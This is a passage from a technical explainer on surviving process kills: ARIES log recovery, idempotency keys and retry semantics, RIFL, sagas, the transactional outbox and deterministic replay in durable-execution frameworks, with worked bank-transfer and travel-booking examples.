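| 1 | A 400 | A 500 | 0 |
| 2 | B 350 | B 300 | 5 |
| 3 | C 250 | C 250 | 2 |

The balances on disk add up to 1,050, which is 50 too much. Page 1 lacks a committed change, and page 3 contains an uncommitted one. The correct result is A 400, B 300 and C 300, as if T1 had finished and T2 had never begun.

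**Analysis.** The database finds the checkpoint through the master record and reads the log from record 3 to the end. It restores the two tables from record 4. At record 5, it adds page 2 to the dirty-page table because that record's change may be missing from the disk. Record 6 shows that T1 committed. Record 7 becomes the latest record of T2, which the database must reverse starting from that record. The lowest number in the dirty-page table is 1, so redo must start at record 1, before the checkpoint.

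During **redo**, the database reads forward from record 1 and compares each record's number with the number on the page it changes. It makes the change only if the page's number is lower.

| Log record | Number on the page | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Subtract 100 from A | A 400, page 1 now carries 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Skip | C 250 |
| 5 | 5 | Skip | B 300 |
| 7 | 5 | Add 50 to B | B 350, page 2 now carries 7 |

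The comparison makes redo idempotent, even though adding and subtracting are not. Without it, the database would have added 100 to B a second time and taken another 50 from C.

The balances are now as they were in memory before the kill. Mohan and colleagues call this "repeating history". Redo adds T2's 50 to B, even though undo will take it away again, because this guarantees that all of T2's changes are present when undo begins. If redo had skipped record 7 because T2 never committed, undo would have subtracted 50 that was not in the page. The page number couldn't reliably prevent such errors, because one number covers all the rows on the page and different transactions may have changed them.

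**Undo.** The database starts with T2's latest change, in record 7, and subtracts 50 from B. It also writes a compensation log record, which describes this reversal and gives the number of the next record to undo:

- Record 8: subtract 50 from B; next to undo, record 2.

It then reverses record 2 by adding 50 to C, and closes the transaction:

- Record 9: add 50 to C; nothing left to undo.
- Record 10: T2 has ended.

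The accounts hold 400, 300 and 300. If several transactions are unfinished, ARIES undoes them all in one backward sweep, always taking the record with the highest number next.

### A second kill, during undo

Now suppose the database is killed again after reversing record 7 but before reversing record 2. It restarts with the analysis pass. What it does next to page 2 depends on what had reached the disk.

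| On disk at the second kill | Redo on page 2 | Undo | Final balance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log up to record 7; page 2 has B 300 and number 5 | Record 7: B becomes 350 | Records 7 and 2 | 300 |
| Log up to record 8; page 2 has B 300 and number 5 | Records 7 and 8: B becomes 350, then 300 | Record 2 | 300 |
| Log up to record 8; page 2 has B 300 and number 8 | None | Record 2 | 300 |

In each case A ends at 400 and C at 300, as they would have without the second kill. When record 8 is in the log, the database treats it as an ordinary change during redo. During undo, the database never reverses a compensation record, so it uses record 8 only to find where to continue and goes straight to record 2.

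If page 2 had reached the disk with number 8 but the log ended at record 7, redo would skip record 7 and undo would reverse it a second time, leaving B with the wrong value, 250. The write-ahead rule prevents this by requiring the database to flush record 8 before it writes the page, so the rule has to apply during recovery as well as normal operation.

A database can safely be killed any number of times during recovery because every attempt works towards the same final state, whatever the previous attempt completed. Redo skips any change that is already in the page, and a compensation record prevents the database from reversing the same change twice. Without this repeatability, an operator would need to check whether a database was recovering before killing it, and a power cut during recovery could ruin the data.

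Some earlier systems lacked this property or achieved it with more overhead. According to Mohan and colleagues, IBM's IMS could undo the same change several times, while DB2 and Tandem's NonStop SQL could also undo the compensation records and then have to compensate again. Repeated failures kept lengthening the log, which caused severe problems for customers. ARIES writes at most one compensation record for each change, however often recovery restarts. A small computer can therefore reserve enough log space in advance to reverse every open transaction.

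If the database is repeatedly killed before it finishes its redo pass, it may repeat the same work at every start. ARIES can take checkpoints during recovery so that the next attempt requires less work.

### Keeping the old data until the new data is complete

A program can also leave its existing data intact while it writes a new version elsewhere, then switch to the new version in one indivisible step. Redis does this for its snapshots by renaming a finished temporary file over the old snapshot, and the same method suits any small file. The temporary file must be on the same file system as the file it replaces. If the program doesn't flush the temporary file to disk before the rename, a power cut could leave an incomplete file under the final name, and many applications get such details wrong. Flushing the directory after the rename protects the new name as well.

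A rename would protect the bank transfer if both balances were in the same file. If they were in two files, the program could still be killed between the two renames. The program also has to copy the whole file to change one balance, which is impractical for a large database.

Copy-on-write applies the same idea to pages. IBM's System R, an early relational database, wrote changed pages to new places on disk and switched to a new map of page locations at each checkpoint. After a crash it went back to the map from the last completed checkpoint, so it always started from an intact set of pages. But a checkpoint could include changes from a transaction that never finished, and it lacked changes that other transactions committed later. System R therefore also needed a log to undo the unfinished changes and redo the committed ones.

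Mohan and colleagues list several drawbacks of this method. Checkpoints take a lot of work, the old copies take up space, and the map needs disk operations of its own. Pages that were next to each other also end up scattered over the disk, so reading them in order is slower.

The switch from old data to new must also survive a kill. *MMLA* (2026) describes a protocol in which the program stores all the new data, then writes a small record pointing to it. If that record fails its checksum, recovery uses the previous record. The paper proves that a single crash leaves either the complete old state or the complete new one, but does not test the protocol on any real storage system.

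In append-only storage, the log itself contains the data. A program writes new values at the end of the log and keeps an index of where each item's latest version is. *Tidehunter* (2026) describes a database of this kind. When the database starts, it reads the latest snapshot of its index and replays the log entries written since. It does this after a normal shutdown as well as after a crash, so it follows the "start = recover" half of Candea and Fox's rule.

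Append-only designs differ in what they do with data written after the last checkpoint. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes a file system that writes a checkpoint every 30 seconds. After a crash, it reads past the last checkpoint and tries to recover the newer data from summaries stored alongside it. To help with this, it records each change to a directory before writing the directory itself, which is another use of writing ahead. The archive database in *A Fast Ethereum-Compatible Forkless Database* (2025) takes a simpler approach, returning to the last valid checkpoint and ignoring everything after it. This avoids the overhead of transactions, but the database never confirms that a particular write is safe, so it would not suit banking.

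### What determines recovery time

The redo pass has to start from the oldest change that may be missing from the disk. Haerder and Reuter point out that the most frequently used pages cause the most trouble. Such a page can stay in memory for a long time, collecting changes from many transactions, and recovery has to go back to the first of them. Without checkpoints, the amount of redo would grow with the time since the last crash, so databases that crashed least often would take the longest to restart.

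The simplest checkpoint stops new transactions, waits for the current ones to finish and writes all the changed ("dirty") pages to disk. Haerder and Reuter estimated that the writing alone would take about 10 seconds with a 6-megabyte buffer, which was large in 1983. They preferred a fuzzy checkpoint, which normally records only which pages are dirty. If a page has remained dirty since the previous checkpoint, the database writes it to disk. Redo then never has to go back more than two checkpoint intervals, and the checkpoints need only about 3 percent as many disk operations as writing every dirty page each time.

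More frequent checkpoints reduce recovery time but add work during normal operation. Haerder and Reuter advise minimizing that extra work, as long as recovery work has a fixed limit, because crashes should be rare. A crash-only system restarts more often, so its operators have reason to checkpoint more often.

Undo time depends on the longest unfinished transaction. If a program has been changing millions of rows for three hours, the database may need a long time to reverse those changes, even if the last checkpoint was a minute ago. Mohan and colleagues suggest opening the database to new transactions after redo and undoing the old ones in the background. The database must first lock the rows that still contain uncommitted changes, so new transactions that need those rows have to wait.

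In *Constant Time Recovery in Azure SQL Database*, Antonopoulos, Byrne and colleagues remove most of this wait by combining ARIES with multi-version storage, which keeps earlier versions of each row. After a crash, the database can mark an unfinished transaction as aborted, give readers the last committed version, and clean up the unwanted versions later, so recovery time no longer depends on the size of the transaction. The original Postgres design, which Candea and Fox admired for its quick recovery, also relied on old versions.

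This method also reduces the size of the log. Under ARIES, the database has to keep the log back to the first change of the oldest open transaction, in case it has to undo it. With old versions available, the database can discard log records while a long transaction is still running. According to Microsoft's *Accelerated database recovery*, the feature has been available in SQL Server since 2019, and customers of Azure SQL Database cannot turn it off. But the old versions take up space, and the database eventually has to remove them.

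Some newer databases separate the machines that process transactions from those that store data. In *Nemo* (2026), a processing machine that restarts has an empty buffer and rebuilds it by replaying the log from the last checkpoint. Redo is idempotent because the log records contain the new values of the rows, so replaying a change that has already reached storage writes the same value again. ARIES log records may instead contain operations such as "add 100", so ARIES relies on the log sequence number stored on each page to avoid applying a change twice.

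Any structure outside the database's normal pages needs recovery too. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) adds a separate index for finding similar items, such as images or passages of text. The researchers killed PostgreSQL at a random point, cleared the operating system's file cache, restarted the database and compared the index with the table. PostgreSQL's own recovery took about 900 milliseconds. An earlier version of the index added 495 milliseconds with a workload of 10 million items and 4,099 with 100 million, because it scanned a status page for every part of the index. The redesigned version took about 20 milliseconds at both sizes. A power cut would be a harder test than killing the process.

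### Effects outside the database

Undo can only reverse changes that the log describes. Haerder and Reuter describe a transfer program that sends the message "TRANSFER DONE" just before it asks the database to commit. If the message went straight to the customer and the database was killed before it committed, recovery would reverse a transfer that the customer believed was complete.

The program can avoid this by holding the message until the transaction has committed. ARIES handles file deletion in a similar way. Restoring a deleted file would require a copy of its whole contents in the log, so the database logs the pending deletion and waits until the commit is certain before deleting the file. If the database is killed after the commit but before the deletion, recovery deletes the file.

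The database can easily finish deleting a file after a crash because it can check whether the file is still there. An email or a payment sent through another bank is harder to handle because the log cannot show whether it arrived, so a program that continues after being killed needs other ways to deal with that uncertainty. The database also cannot withdraw a committed transaction. Haerder and Reuter say that if the data in it was wrong, somebody has to correct it with a new transaction that has the opposite effect.

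The log does not protect the reply to the customer. If the database dies after the commit record reaches the disk but before the reply goes out, recovery keeps the transfer, but the customer gets no reply. If it dies just before the record reaches the disk, the customer sees the same thing, but recovery removes the transfer. If the customer sends the order again, the database will treat it as a new transaction, and in the first case it will move the money twice.

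## When is it safe to send the same request twice?

A request is safe to repeat if the receiver can recognise the repeat and answer it without acting again, or if acting again changes nothing. Fewer operations meet the second condition than programmers tend to assume, because somebody else may have changed the data between the two requests.

### What a timeout leaves open

A request has an ambiguous outcome if the sender cannot tell whether it took effect. For example, a program might send a bank a request to move 100 from account A to account B and get no reply.

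| What happened | If the program gives up | If it sends the order again |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the order | The money never moves | Correct |
| The bank's server died before committing the transfer | The money never moves | Correct |
| The server committed the transfer and died before replying | Correct | The money moves twice |
| The network lost the reply | Correct | The money moves twice |
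| The order is still waiting in a queue | The money moves later | The money moves twice |

The program cannot distinguish between the five cases, and neither policy is right in all of them. The last row is a late commit, a request that takes effect after the sender has stopped waiting. Checking the balance before resending does not prevent a duplicate in this case. The program finds that A still holds 500, treats the order as lost and sends another, and the bank then carries out both.

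Even after receiving a reply, a client may not know whether its request took effect. Stripe, a payment company, tells its customers in *Advanced error handling* to treat the outcome of a request that returns error 500, a general server error, as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects before it failed.

### At most once, at least once, "exactly once"

If a sender never repeats a request, delivery is at-most-once, and some requests will have no effect. Repeating a request until a reply arrives gives at-least-once delivery, provided that the sender keeps running and the receiver eventually answers, but some requests will take effect several times. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both as relatively simple to build. For programs that run on its service for multi-step tasks, AWS recommends at-least-once for steps that are safe to repeat, and at-most-once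 for steps such as charging a card or sending a text message. Once somebody notices a missed charge, it is usually easier to correct than a double one.

"Exactly once" usually means that the sender repeats a request until it gets a reply, while the receiver acts only on the first copy and answers later copies with the reply it saved. The term rarely means that each message is delivered only once.

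Even when a message queue offers exactly-once delivery, a task can be lost or repeated, as Brooker (2014) argues. If the queue deletes a task before the worker has done it, a kill in between loses the task, and if the queue deletes it afterwards, a kill in between leaves the task to be done again. Brooker knew of no good solution that covers every kind of side effect and suspected that none exists. He wrote that the simplest practical answer is to make the tasks idempotent.

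An application also cannot rely on the network to catch repeated requests. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, already resends lost data and discards duplicates, but only within one connection between two running processes. If either process dies, the connection ends. When the application reconnects and repeats its request, TCP treats it as new data. A TCP acknowledgement also shows only that the other machine has received the bytes. The program there may die before reading them, or pass the work to another company's service. In a large service, the repeat may reach a different server that has no record of the first attempt.

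Only the application has the information to determine whether two messages request the same work, so its designers have to assume that any request may arrive twice, late or out of order. Messaging software can handle some of these cases if both sides use the same system, but separately built services often do not.

### What the formula leaves out

In mathematics, a function f is idempotent if

f(f(x)) = f(x)

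for every x. Here x can stand for the state of the accounts and f for the effect of a request. Setting a balance to 400 passes this test. Subtracting 100 fails it, because f(x) is x − 100 but f(f(x)) is x − 200. As Jessitron (2013), in *Idempotence in math and computing*, points out, the mathematical term covers only functions that can take their own output as input. Programmers apply the word more loosely, to operations of any kind.

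The formula assumes that nothing happens between the two applications. Lee, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, give an example in which something does:

1. An object holds the value 1. Client B writes 2, and the server stores it but crashes before replying.
2. The server restarts. Client A reads 2 and writes 3.
3. Client B, still without a reply, writes 2 again.

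Client A's change is lost, even though writing 2 is idempotent by the formula f(f(x)) = f(x). The server has computed f(g(f(x))), where f is the write of 2 and g is A's write, and the formula does not cover that case. Similarly, engmark writes in *Faux idempotence* that when a script tries to apply X twice, the sequence is almost always X, Y, X, where Y is outside the programmer's control.

Retrying a request can also change the order in which requests are processed. Suppose an account holds 100 and a queue contains a deposit of 50 followed by a payment of 150. A worker takes the deposit and crashes before processing it. The queue makes the deposit available again only after a timeout, so the restarted worker may process the payment first and overdraw the account. dtornow225 uses a similar case to show that making transfers idempotent does not by itself prevent overdrafts.

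The formula describes the state but not the reply. Deleting a file twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but the second reply may be "not found", which a program could mistake for a failure.

It also assumes that the receiver can identify "the same request", which isn't always possible from the wording alone. An Amazon article quoted on the web annotation service Hypothesis gives the example of a customer who asks twice for the same kind of virtual machine and may really want two. Conversely, "Pay invoice 17" and "pay 100 to the supplier on invoice 17" may express one intention, but a server that compares text will treat them as two requests. Amazon prefers to have the caller attach an identifier that marks what it intends as one action.

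### Which operations can be repeated

| Operation | Repeated immediately | Repeated after another client has acted | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 400 | No further change | Overwrites the other client's change | Set A to 400 only if its version number is still 7 |
| Add 100 to B | Adds 200 in total | Adds 200 in total | Attach an identifier to the request |
| Append a line to a file | Two copies | Two copies, perhaps with other lines between them | Give the line an identifier and drop duplicates |
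| Create an order, with a number chosen by the server | Two orders | Two orders | Let the client choose the number, and reject a number already in use |
| Delete the file "report" | No further change | May delete a new file with that name | Delete by an identifier that nobody reuses |
| Set A to 400 if its version is 7 | Fails, because the version is now 8 | Fails | Store the request's identifier with the new value |

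HTTP, the protocol of the web, classifies requests similarly. Its standard defines GET (read), PUT (replace) and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST (often used to create things) or PATCH (change part of something). These labels describe the intended effect, and programmers still have to write code that produces it. For example, Shopify's *Idempotent requests* describes updates and deletions as generally idempotent but lists exceptions.

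The last row of the table shows a conditional write, which takes effect only if the data still meets a stated condition. The condition should check a version number that rises with every change, because the data can change and later return to an old value. Suppose a program sends "set A to 400 if it is 500", and the server does so but the reply is lost. Somebody then deposits 100, which brings A back to 500. When the program repeats its request, the condition is met, so the server sets A to 400 again and the deposit is lost. With version numbers, the server would reject the repeated request because the version had changed.

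The sender still can't determine from that rejection whether version 8 came from its own first attempt or from another client's change. Lee and colleagues describe a remedy for databases with transactions. The client includes an extra object with a unique identifier in the transaction and later checks whether that object exists.

### The idempotency key

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that the server carries out the request at most once, even if the client sends it again. This is simplest to implement when everything the request changes is in one database.

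1. The client chooses a random key for the action and saves the key and the order in durable state.
2. It sends both to the server.
3. The server begins a transaction and inserts a row with the client's account, the key and a fingerprint of the order, such as a checksum. The database allows only one row for each combination of account and key.
4. If the insertion succeeds, the server makes the change, adds its reply to the row and commits everything together. Only then does it send the reply.
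5. If the row already exists, the server compares fingerprints. It returns the stored reply if they match and an error if they differ.
6. A client that gets no reply returns to step 2 with the same key and the same order.

A client that doesn't save its key in step 1 can safely retry after a network failure, but not after being killed and restarted. It would then generate a new key, and the server would accept the repeat as a new order. Stripe advises programs that retry across restarts to store the key. It also suggests deriving the key from something that already exists, such as a shopping cart's number, so that a restarted program can recreate it.

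Step 4 must be a single atomic write. The table shows what happens to the transfer from A (500) to B (200) if the server is killed and the client then repeats the order. The money itself always moves in one atomic step.

| How the server works | Left by the kill | After the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the money, then stores the key; killed in between | A 400, B 300, no key | A 300, B 400: the money has moved twice |
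| Stores the key with the reply "done", then moves the money; killed in between | A 500, B 200, key marked "done" | A 500, B 200: the client receives "done", but nothing has moved |
| Does both in one transaction; killed before the commit | A 500, B 200, no key | A 400, B 300: correct |
| Does both in one transaction; killed after the commit, before the reply | A 400, B 300, key marked "done" | A 400, B 300: correct |

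Some servers first store the key as "in progress" in a separate write, so that other servers can see it. If the server is then killed, the key can stay "in progress" forever and block every repeat of the request. OpenReplay recommends putting a lease on the key's row. When the lease expires, another server can take over, but it can safely start the request again only if the database has rolled back the first attempt and the first server cannot resume.

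Brandur notes in *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* that requests are easier to make safe to repeat if they change only the server's own transactional database. A shop's server that charges a card through another company cannot commit the charge and the idempotency key in one transaction. The server may be unable to determine whether the charge succeeded, so it needs to send a key to that company too. In Shopify's *Building resilient GraphQL APIs using idempotency*, the payment service also records which named step each request has reached, so a repeat can continue from there.

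### Scope, expiry and conflicting repeats

Two clients may choose the same key by accident, or one may guess another's key to obtain the stored reply. The server should therefore look up the key together with the client's account, as in step 3.

Servers eventually delete keys, and then treat a repeated request as new. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in the older API v1 and recognises repeats for 30 days in API v2. Lead Bank allows 48 hours. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* gives defaults of 24 hours for real payments and 120 seconds in the test environment, so a test that waits three minutes before retrying can produce a duplicate that would not occur in production.

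Key expiry is especially dangerous for killed processes. A program that is killed on Friday and restarts on Monday may send a key that the server has since deleted, so it should store the time of the first attempt along with the key. Stripe tells API v1 clients not to retry after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one. They should look up the payment instead, and contact Stripe if they still cannot tell what happened.

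A client that sends the same key with a different order usually has a bug. Returning the old reply would falsely indicate that the server had carried out the new order. Since the change described in Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), Stripe has rejected requests that reuse a key with altered parameters. Before that, it returned an error only if the client reused the key for a different type of request.

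If two copies of a request arrive at the same moment, the database's uniqueness rule lets one through, and the other must wait or receive an error. Stripe returns error 409, which means the client should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second operation.

### When the first attempt failed

Services differ most in how they handle repeats of a failed request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that API v1 saves the first reply once execution has begun, even if that reply is a 500 error. It does not save earlier errors, such as those for invalid parameters, so the client can correct the request and try again. In API v2, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, a repeat makes the server retry the part that failed. Ripple's *Idempotency* says that the server deletes the idempotency key after any failure.

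| Service | Repeat after success | Repeat after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe API v1 | The stored reply | The stored error, if execution had begun |
| Stripe API v2 | No new changes; an updated reply | Another attempt at the failed work, or an explanation of why it cannot succeed |
| Ripple | The stored reply | A new attempt |

Stripe's policy in API v1 is cautious, but a client can keep receiving the same error for a payment that went through. After an incident, Stripe tries to reconcile such operations and sends notices of anything it created, though the stored error stays the same. It advises clients to put their own identifier in each order so they can match these notices to their records. Ripple's convenient policy is safe only if a failed request is guaranteed to have had no effect.

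Payment services can give conflicting advice about when to retry with a new idempotency key. PayFacto's *API 2.0* manual tells the client to generate a new key and resend if an internal error prevented the server from recording a reply for the original key. Stripe warns against using a new key before the client has resolved the original outcome. If a charge had succeeded and only its reply was missing, following PayFacto's instruction would charge the customer twice.

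Idempotency keys still have no finished standard. *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2020) proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The latest version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), is still a working draft and expires in April 2027. It recommends error 400 when a required key is missing, 422 when a key is reused with a different request, and 409 when the original request is still in progress. Servers may set their own expiry rules for keys but must publish them.

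The draft's advice on failed requests has also changed. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) recommended returning the earlier result, whether success or error, much as Stripe's API v1 does. The 2026 version instead recommends a reply consistent with completing the request as the user intended, which also allows API v2's approach. Its list of changes marks this wording as still open for discussion. An unfamiliar server may ignore the key entirely, so programmers have to read each service's documentation.

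### RIFL: deleting results without guessing

An expiry time is a guess about how long a client might keep retrying. Lee and colleagues wanted a design that never repeats an operation unnoticed, and built RIFL, a package that they added to RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps its data in memory. Each request carries a client number and a sequence number. The server stores a completion record, containing these numbers and the result, in the same atomic log write as the change itself. When a request arrives, the server finds it in one of four conditions:

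- **New:** the server carries it out.
- **Completed:** the server returns the stored result.
- **In progress:** the server ignores the repeat or replies that the work is still under way.
- **Stale:** the client has already confirmed that it received the result, so the server returns an error.

If a server crashes, others take over its data, and a repeated request may go to a server that never received the original. RIFL therefore keeps each completion record with the object that the request changed and moves the two together. For an operation on several objects, it keeps the record with one of them.

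Each request also carries the lowest sequence number for which the client still has no reply, so that the server can delete the records below it. Suppose a client has sent requests 1 to 5 and received replies to 1, 2 and 4. Its next request carries the number 3, and the server deletes records 1 and 2. The server keeps record 4, even though the client has that reply, because the client sends only one number, which is quicker to send and process than a full list. To limit the build-up of records behind a slow request, RIFL allows each client at most 512 requests whose records the server cannot yet delete.

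A dead client never confirms anything, so each client number has a 30-minute lease, which the client renews after 15 minutes. If the lease lapses, the server deletes that client's records and rejects further requests under that number. A live client that was cut off for an hour may not know whether its last request took effect, but if it sends the request again, it gets an error and the operation isn't repeated. If the server only deleted records after a set time, it would accept the repeat as a new request.

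RIFL raised the median time for a small write from 13.5 to 14.0 microseconds, with no measurable loss of throughput. With a million simulated clients, the median was 14.6 microseconds. The package took about 1,200 lines of code, and each existing operation needed fewer than 20 more. These figures come from a fast research cluster whose storage system already kept a log. Lee and colleagues extended the log to write a change and its completion record atomically. A system without a log would need another way to do this.

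The guarantee holds only while the client keeps its state. If a client is killed and loses its sequence numbers, its unfinished requests may or may not have taken effect. Lee and colleagues suggest using the same method at every layer, so that a web browser, for example, would number its own requests to a shop's server. But the browser can crash too, and its user, who has no sequence numbers, then has to check the order history and decide whether to buy again. This works if the order is there in full or not at all, but a partly filled order is much harder to recognise and correct.

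## How does a task with many steps continue after a kill?

A partly filled order usually comes from a task that spans several systems. A travel agency's program might book a flight with an airline, a car with a rental company and a room with a hotel. Each company can make its own booking in an atomic transaction, but no transaction covers all three, so a hard kill between bookings leaves the customer with part of a trip. A new process can finish booking the trip or cancel it only if durable state records what the old process did.

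### Before a message leaves

Rolling back a program cannot unprint a page or recover money that a cash machine has paid out. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) use the term "outside world" for the people and devices that cannot roll back. Before a program sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later. They trace this requirement, known as the output commit problem, to Strom and Yemini (1985).

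Suppose the agency's program reads an exchange rate of 1.10, quotes a customer 330 dollars for a 300-euro flight, and is killed before saving anything. After a restart, it reads a rate of 1.20 and computes a price of 360 dollars. The customer now has a 330-dollar offer that the agency has no record of.

The program could avoid this by saving its whole state before each message, or by saving only the inputs it cannot predict, such as the exchange rate, and recomputing everything else. The second method works if the system can identify and log every unpredictable event and the program always behaves the same way between those events. Replaying the events in their original order then recreates the state that the kill erased. The program has to save a customer's input before acting on it, because the customer may not be able to supply it again.

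Saving state together and logging both delay messages to the outside. If several cooperating processes save their states together, all of them must finish before any one can send such a message. With logging, a process only has to flush its own log first. Skipping the flush makes the process faster, but after a kill it may be unable to reproduce messages that other processes have already acted on, and those processes then have to roll back too.

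Output commit ensures that a program can return to the point where it was about to send a message. The recovered state doesn't record whether the message went out, so the program may send it again.

### The transactional outbox

Many programs have to change a database and also notify other programs of the change. In an example from arc42's *Transactional Outbox*, a service marks order 4711 as paid and notifies the invoicing and shipping services through a message broker, a system that passes messages between programs. If the service sends the message before it commits the change, it may announce a payment that the database then rolls back, as with "TRANSFER DONE". If it commits first and is killed before it sends the message, the order is marked as paid but the other services are not notified.

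Two-phase commit, a protocol in which several systems prepare a change and then commit it together, could prevent both errors. But Richardson (2025), in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, points out that the database or the broker may not support it, and that engineers often don't want to tie the service to both. Richardson instead describes storing the message in the database, in the same transaction as the change to the order. A separate process, the relay, reads the stored messages and sends them to the broker.

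| Moment of the kill | Result after a restart |
|---|---|
| Before the commit | The order is unpaid and there is no message |
| After the commit, before the relay sends the message | The message waits in the database, and the relay sends it |
| After the relay sends the message, before it records this | The relay sends the message again |

Receivers must therefore recognise repeated messages. The outbox also leaves a delay during which the order is paid but shipping has not received the message, and it protects only the messages that programmers remember to put in it.

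### Sagas

Long database transactions hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga succeeds or compensating transactions amend what the saga has already done. According to *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* (Sookocheff), sagas began mainly as a way to improve performance in a single database. Engineers now use them for tasks that span several services.

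Each step of a saga commits immediately, so other people can see and use its result before the saga has finished. Undoing a step therefore takes a compensation, a new action that counteracts the old one. If T1, T2 and T3 are the steps and C1 and C2 are the compensations for T1 and T2, a saga that cannot complete T3 runs

T1, T2, C2, C1

Backward recovery runs compensations that undo the completed steps. Forward recovery continues with the remaining steps and needs saved state that shows where to resume. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends trying forward recovery first, with retries or an alternative such as booking another hotel, and compensating only when the task cannot progress. It adds that compensations need not always run in exact reverse order.

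### A trip killed after the second booking

Restate, a maker of software for multi-step tasks, also explains sagas with a flight, a car and a hotel. Suppose the agency's program writes a record before and after each request, and gives each request an idempotency key. The log of trip 52 reads:

1. Flight: about to book, key 52-F
2. Flight: booked, reference F81
3. Car: about to book, key 52-C
4. Car: booked, reference C17

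The process is killed at this point. A new process reads the log and requests the hotel room, using the key 52-H. If the hotel is full, the process can offer the customer another hotel. Microsoft advises letting the customer decide whether to give up the flights. If the customer cancels, the process cancels C17 and F81 and records each cancellation.

Recovery is harder if the kill comes after the rental company has made the booking but before the program writes record 4. The log then shows only that the program was about to book a car. To go forward, the new process repeats the request with the key 52-C and receives the reference C17. To go back, it can repeat the request with the same key to get a reference, and then cancel that booking. It cannot skip the car, because the booking may exist, and even if the company answers "no such booking", the original request may still commit late. Repeating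 the request sometimes creates a booking only to cancel it, but if the rental company honours the key, the delayed request cannot create another.

A second kill can interrupt the compensation. If the process cancels the car and dies before recording the cancellation, the next process will cancel it again. Repeating "cancel booking C17" does no harm, but repeating "refund 120 dollars" pays the customer twice. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* therefore requires every compensation to be both retryable and idempotent. ARIES needs only one compensation record per change because the database controls both the data and the log. A travel agency doesn't control a rental company's bookings. If a cancellation keeps failing, Microsoft advises alerting a person.

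### What compensation cannot restore

Even a successful compensation may not fully restore the earlier state. For example, an airline may refund only part of a fare. Restoring the old data can also overwrite other people's changes. If a flight had 10 free seats before the booking and another customer has since taken one, the compensation must raise the number from 8 to 9, because resetting it to 10 would let the airline sell a seat twice.

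Other effects lie outside any system the program can reach. A customer who has read "Your trip is booked" may already have arranged time off work, and a second email corrects the information but does not undo those arrangements. If a program pays 100 to the wrong person and that person spends it, reversing the payment creates a debt that somebody has to collect. Another customer may have rented a car elsewhere while the agency held its last one, and cancelling the booking does not bring that customer back.

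Microsoft advises designers to put irreversible steps after all the critical checks. The agency could book a non-refundable flight last, once it has a car and a room that it can cancel. It could also place temporary holds on all three and confirm them only when it has every hold. If a kill comes before the first confirmation, the holds expire and no compensating steps are needed, but a kill between two confirmations can still leave the trip partly booked.

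### Replaying the program from the start

Writing the log and the recovery code by hand is laborious, and a kill can interrupt a long task at many points. Durable execution frameworks, such as Temporal and Microsoft's Durable Functions on Azure, handle most of the logging and recovery. The programmer writes an ordinary function that calls the steps in order, and the framework records the result of each step.

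As Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* explains, recovery works by running the function again. For the trip, it would go as follows:

1. The worker, the process that runs the function, dies after the framework has recorded the results F81 and C17.
2. Temporal's central service hears nothing before a timeout, 10 seconds by default, and makes the task available to workers again.
3. A worker fetches the recorded history and runs the function from its first line with the original input.
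4. When the function asks for a flight, the framework finds F81 in the history and returns it without contacting the airline. It returns C17 for the car in the same way.
5. The history contains no result for the hotel, so the framework sends a real request.

By step 5, the function's variables have the same values as before the kill. Durable Functions also replays functions when nothing has failed. According to Microsoft's *Durable orchestrations*, it can remove a waiting function from memory, and it reruns the function from the start when there is more work to do. A task that lasts for months therefore uses its recovery code regularly, as Candea and Fox wanted.

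The framework has to both store the history and queue the next step, so it has the same problem as a program that needs an outbox. Azure Storage, the default store for Durable Functions, has no transaction that covers both its tables and its queues. Microsoft says the framework is designed to lose no data if a crash happens between the two writes.

### Why the replay must make the same decisions

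Replay works only if the function is deterministic, meaning that the same input and recorded results always lead it to the same steps in the same order. *Demystifying Determinism in Durable Execution* (Vanlightly, 2025) shows how a customer can pay twice when the function is not deterministic. The function reads the clock, finds that a promotion is still running and charges the discounted price, but fails before sending the receipt. The promotion has ended by the time of the replay, so the function takes the other branch and requests a full-price charge. The history contains no result for that charge, so the framework carries it out.

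In another of his examples, the function's own action changes the decision. The customer has enough loyalty points to pay for an order, so the function deducts them. During the replay, it looks up the customer again, finds too few points left and charges the credit card.

The remedy in both cases is to make the reading a recorded step, so that a replay gets the original time or the original number of points. AWS's *Determinism during replay* applies the same rule to random numbers, files, settings that can change and calls to other services. A call to a language model, which may answer differently each time, also belongs in a recorded step. AWS also warns that if a step adds a receipt to a list kept outside the step, the list is correct on the first run but empty after a replay, because the framework returns the step's recorded result without running its code.

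Temporal compares the steps that a replayed function requests with those in the history. In Temporal's example, a function draws the random number 84 and starts a timer. On replay it draws 14 and skips the timer, and the mismatch stops the replay. Vanlightly notes that some of his double charges would end in such an error on Temporal. The customer would not pay twice, but Temporal would keep retrying the task without progress until somebody fixed the code.

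Changing the program can cause the same failure. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that a task in progress can continue after an edit if the new code still reproduces the recorded sequence. Otherwise the replay fails unless the programmer adds a version marker that keeps old tasks on the old path. Several such edits are likely during a task that runs for months.

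### The gap between an effect and its record

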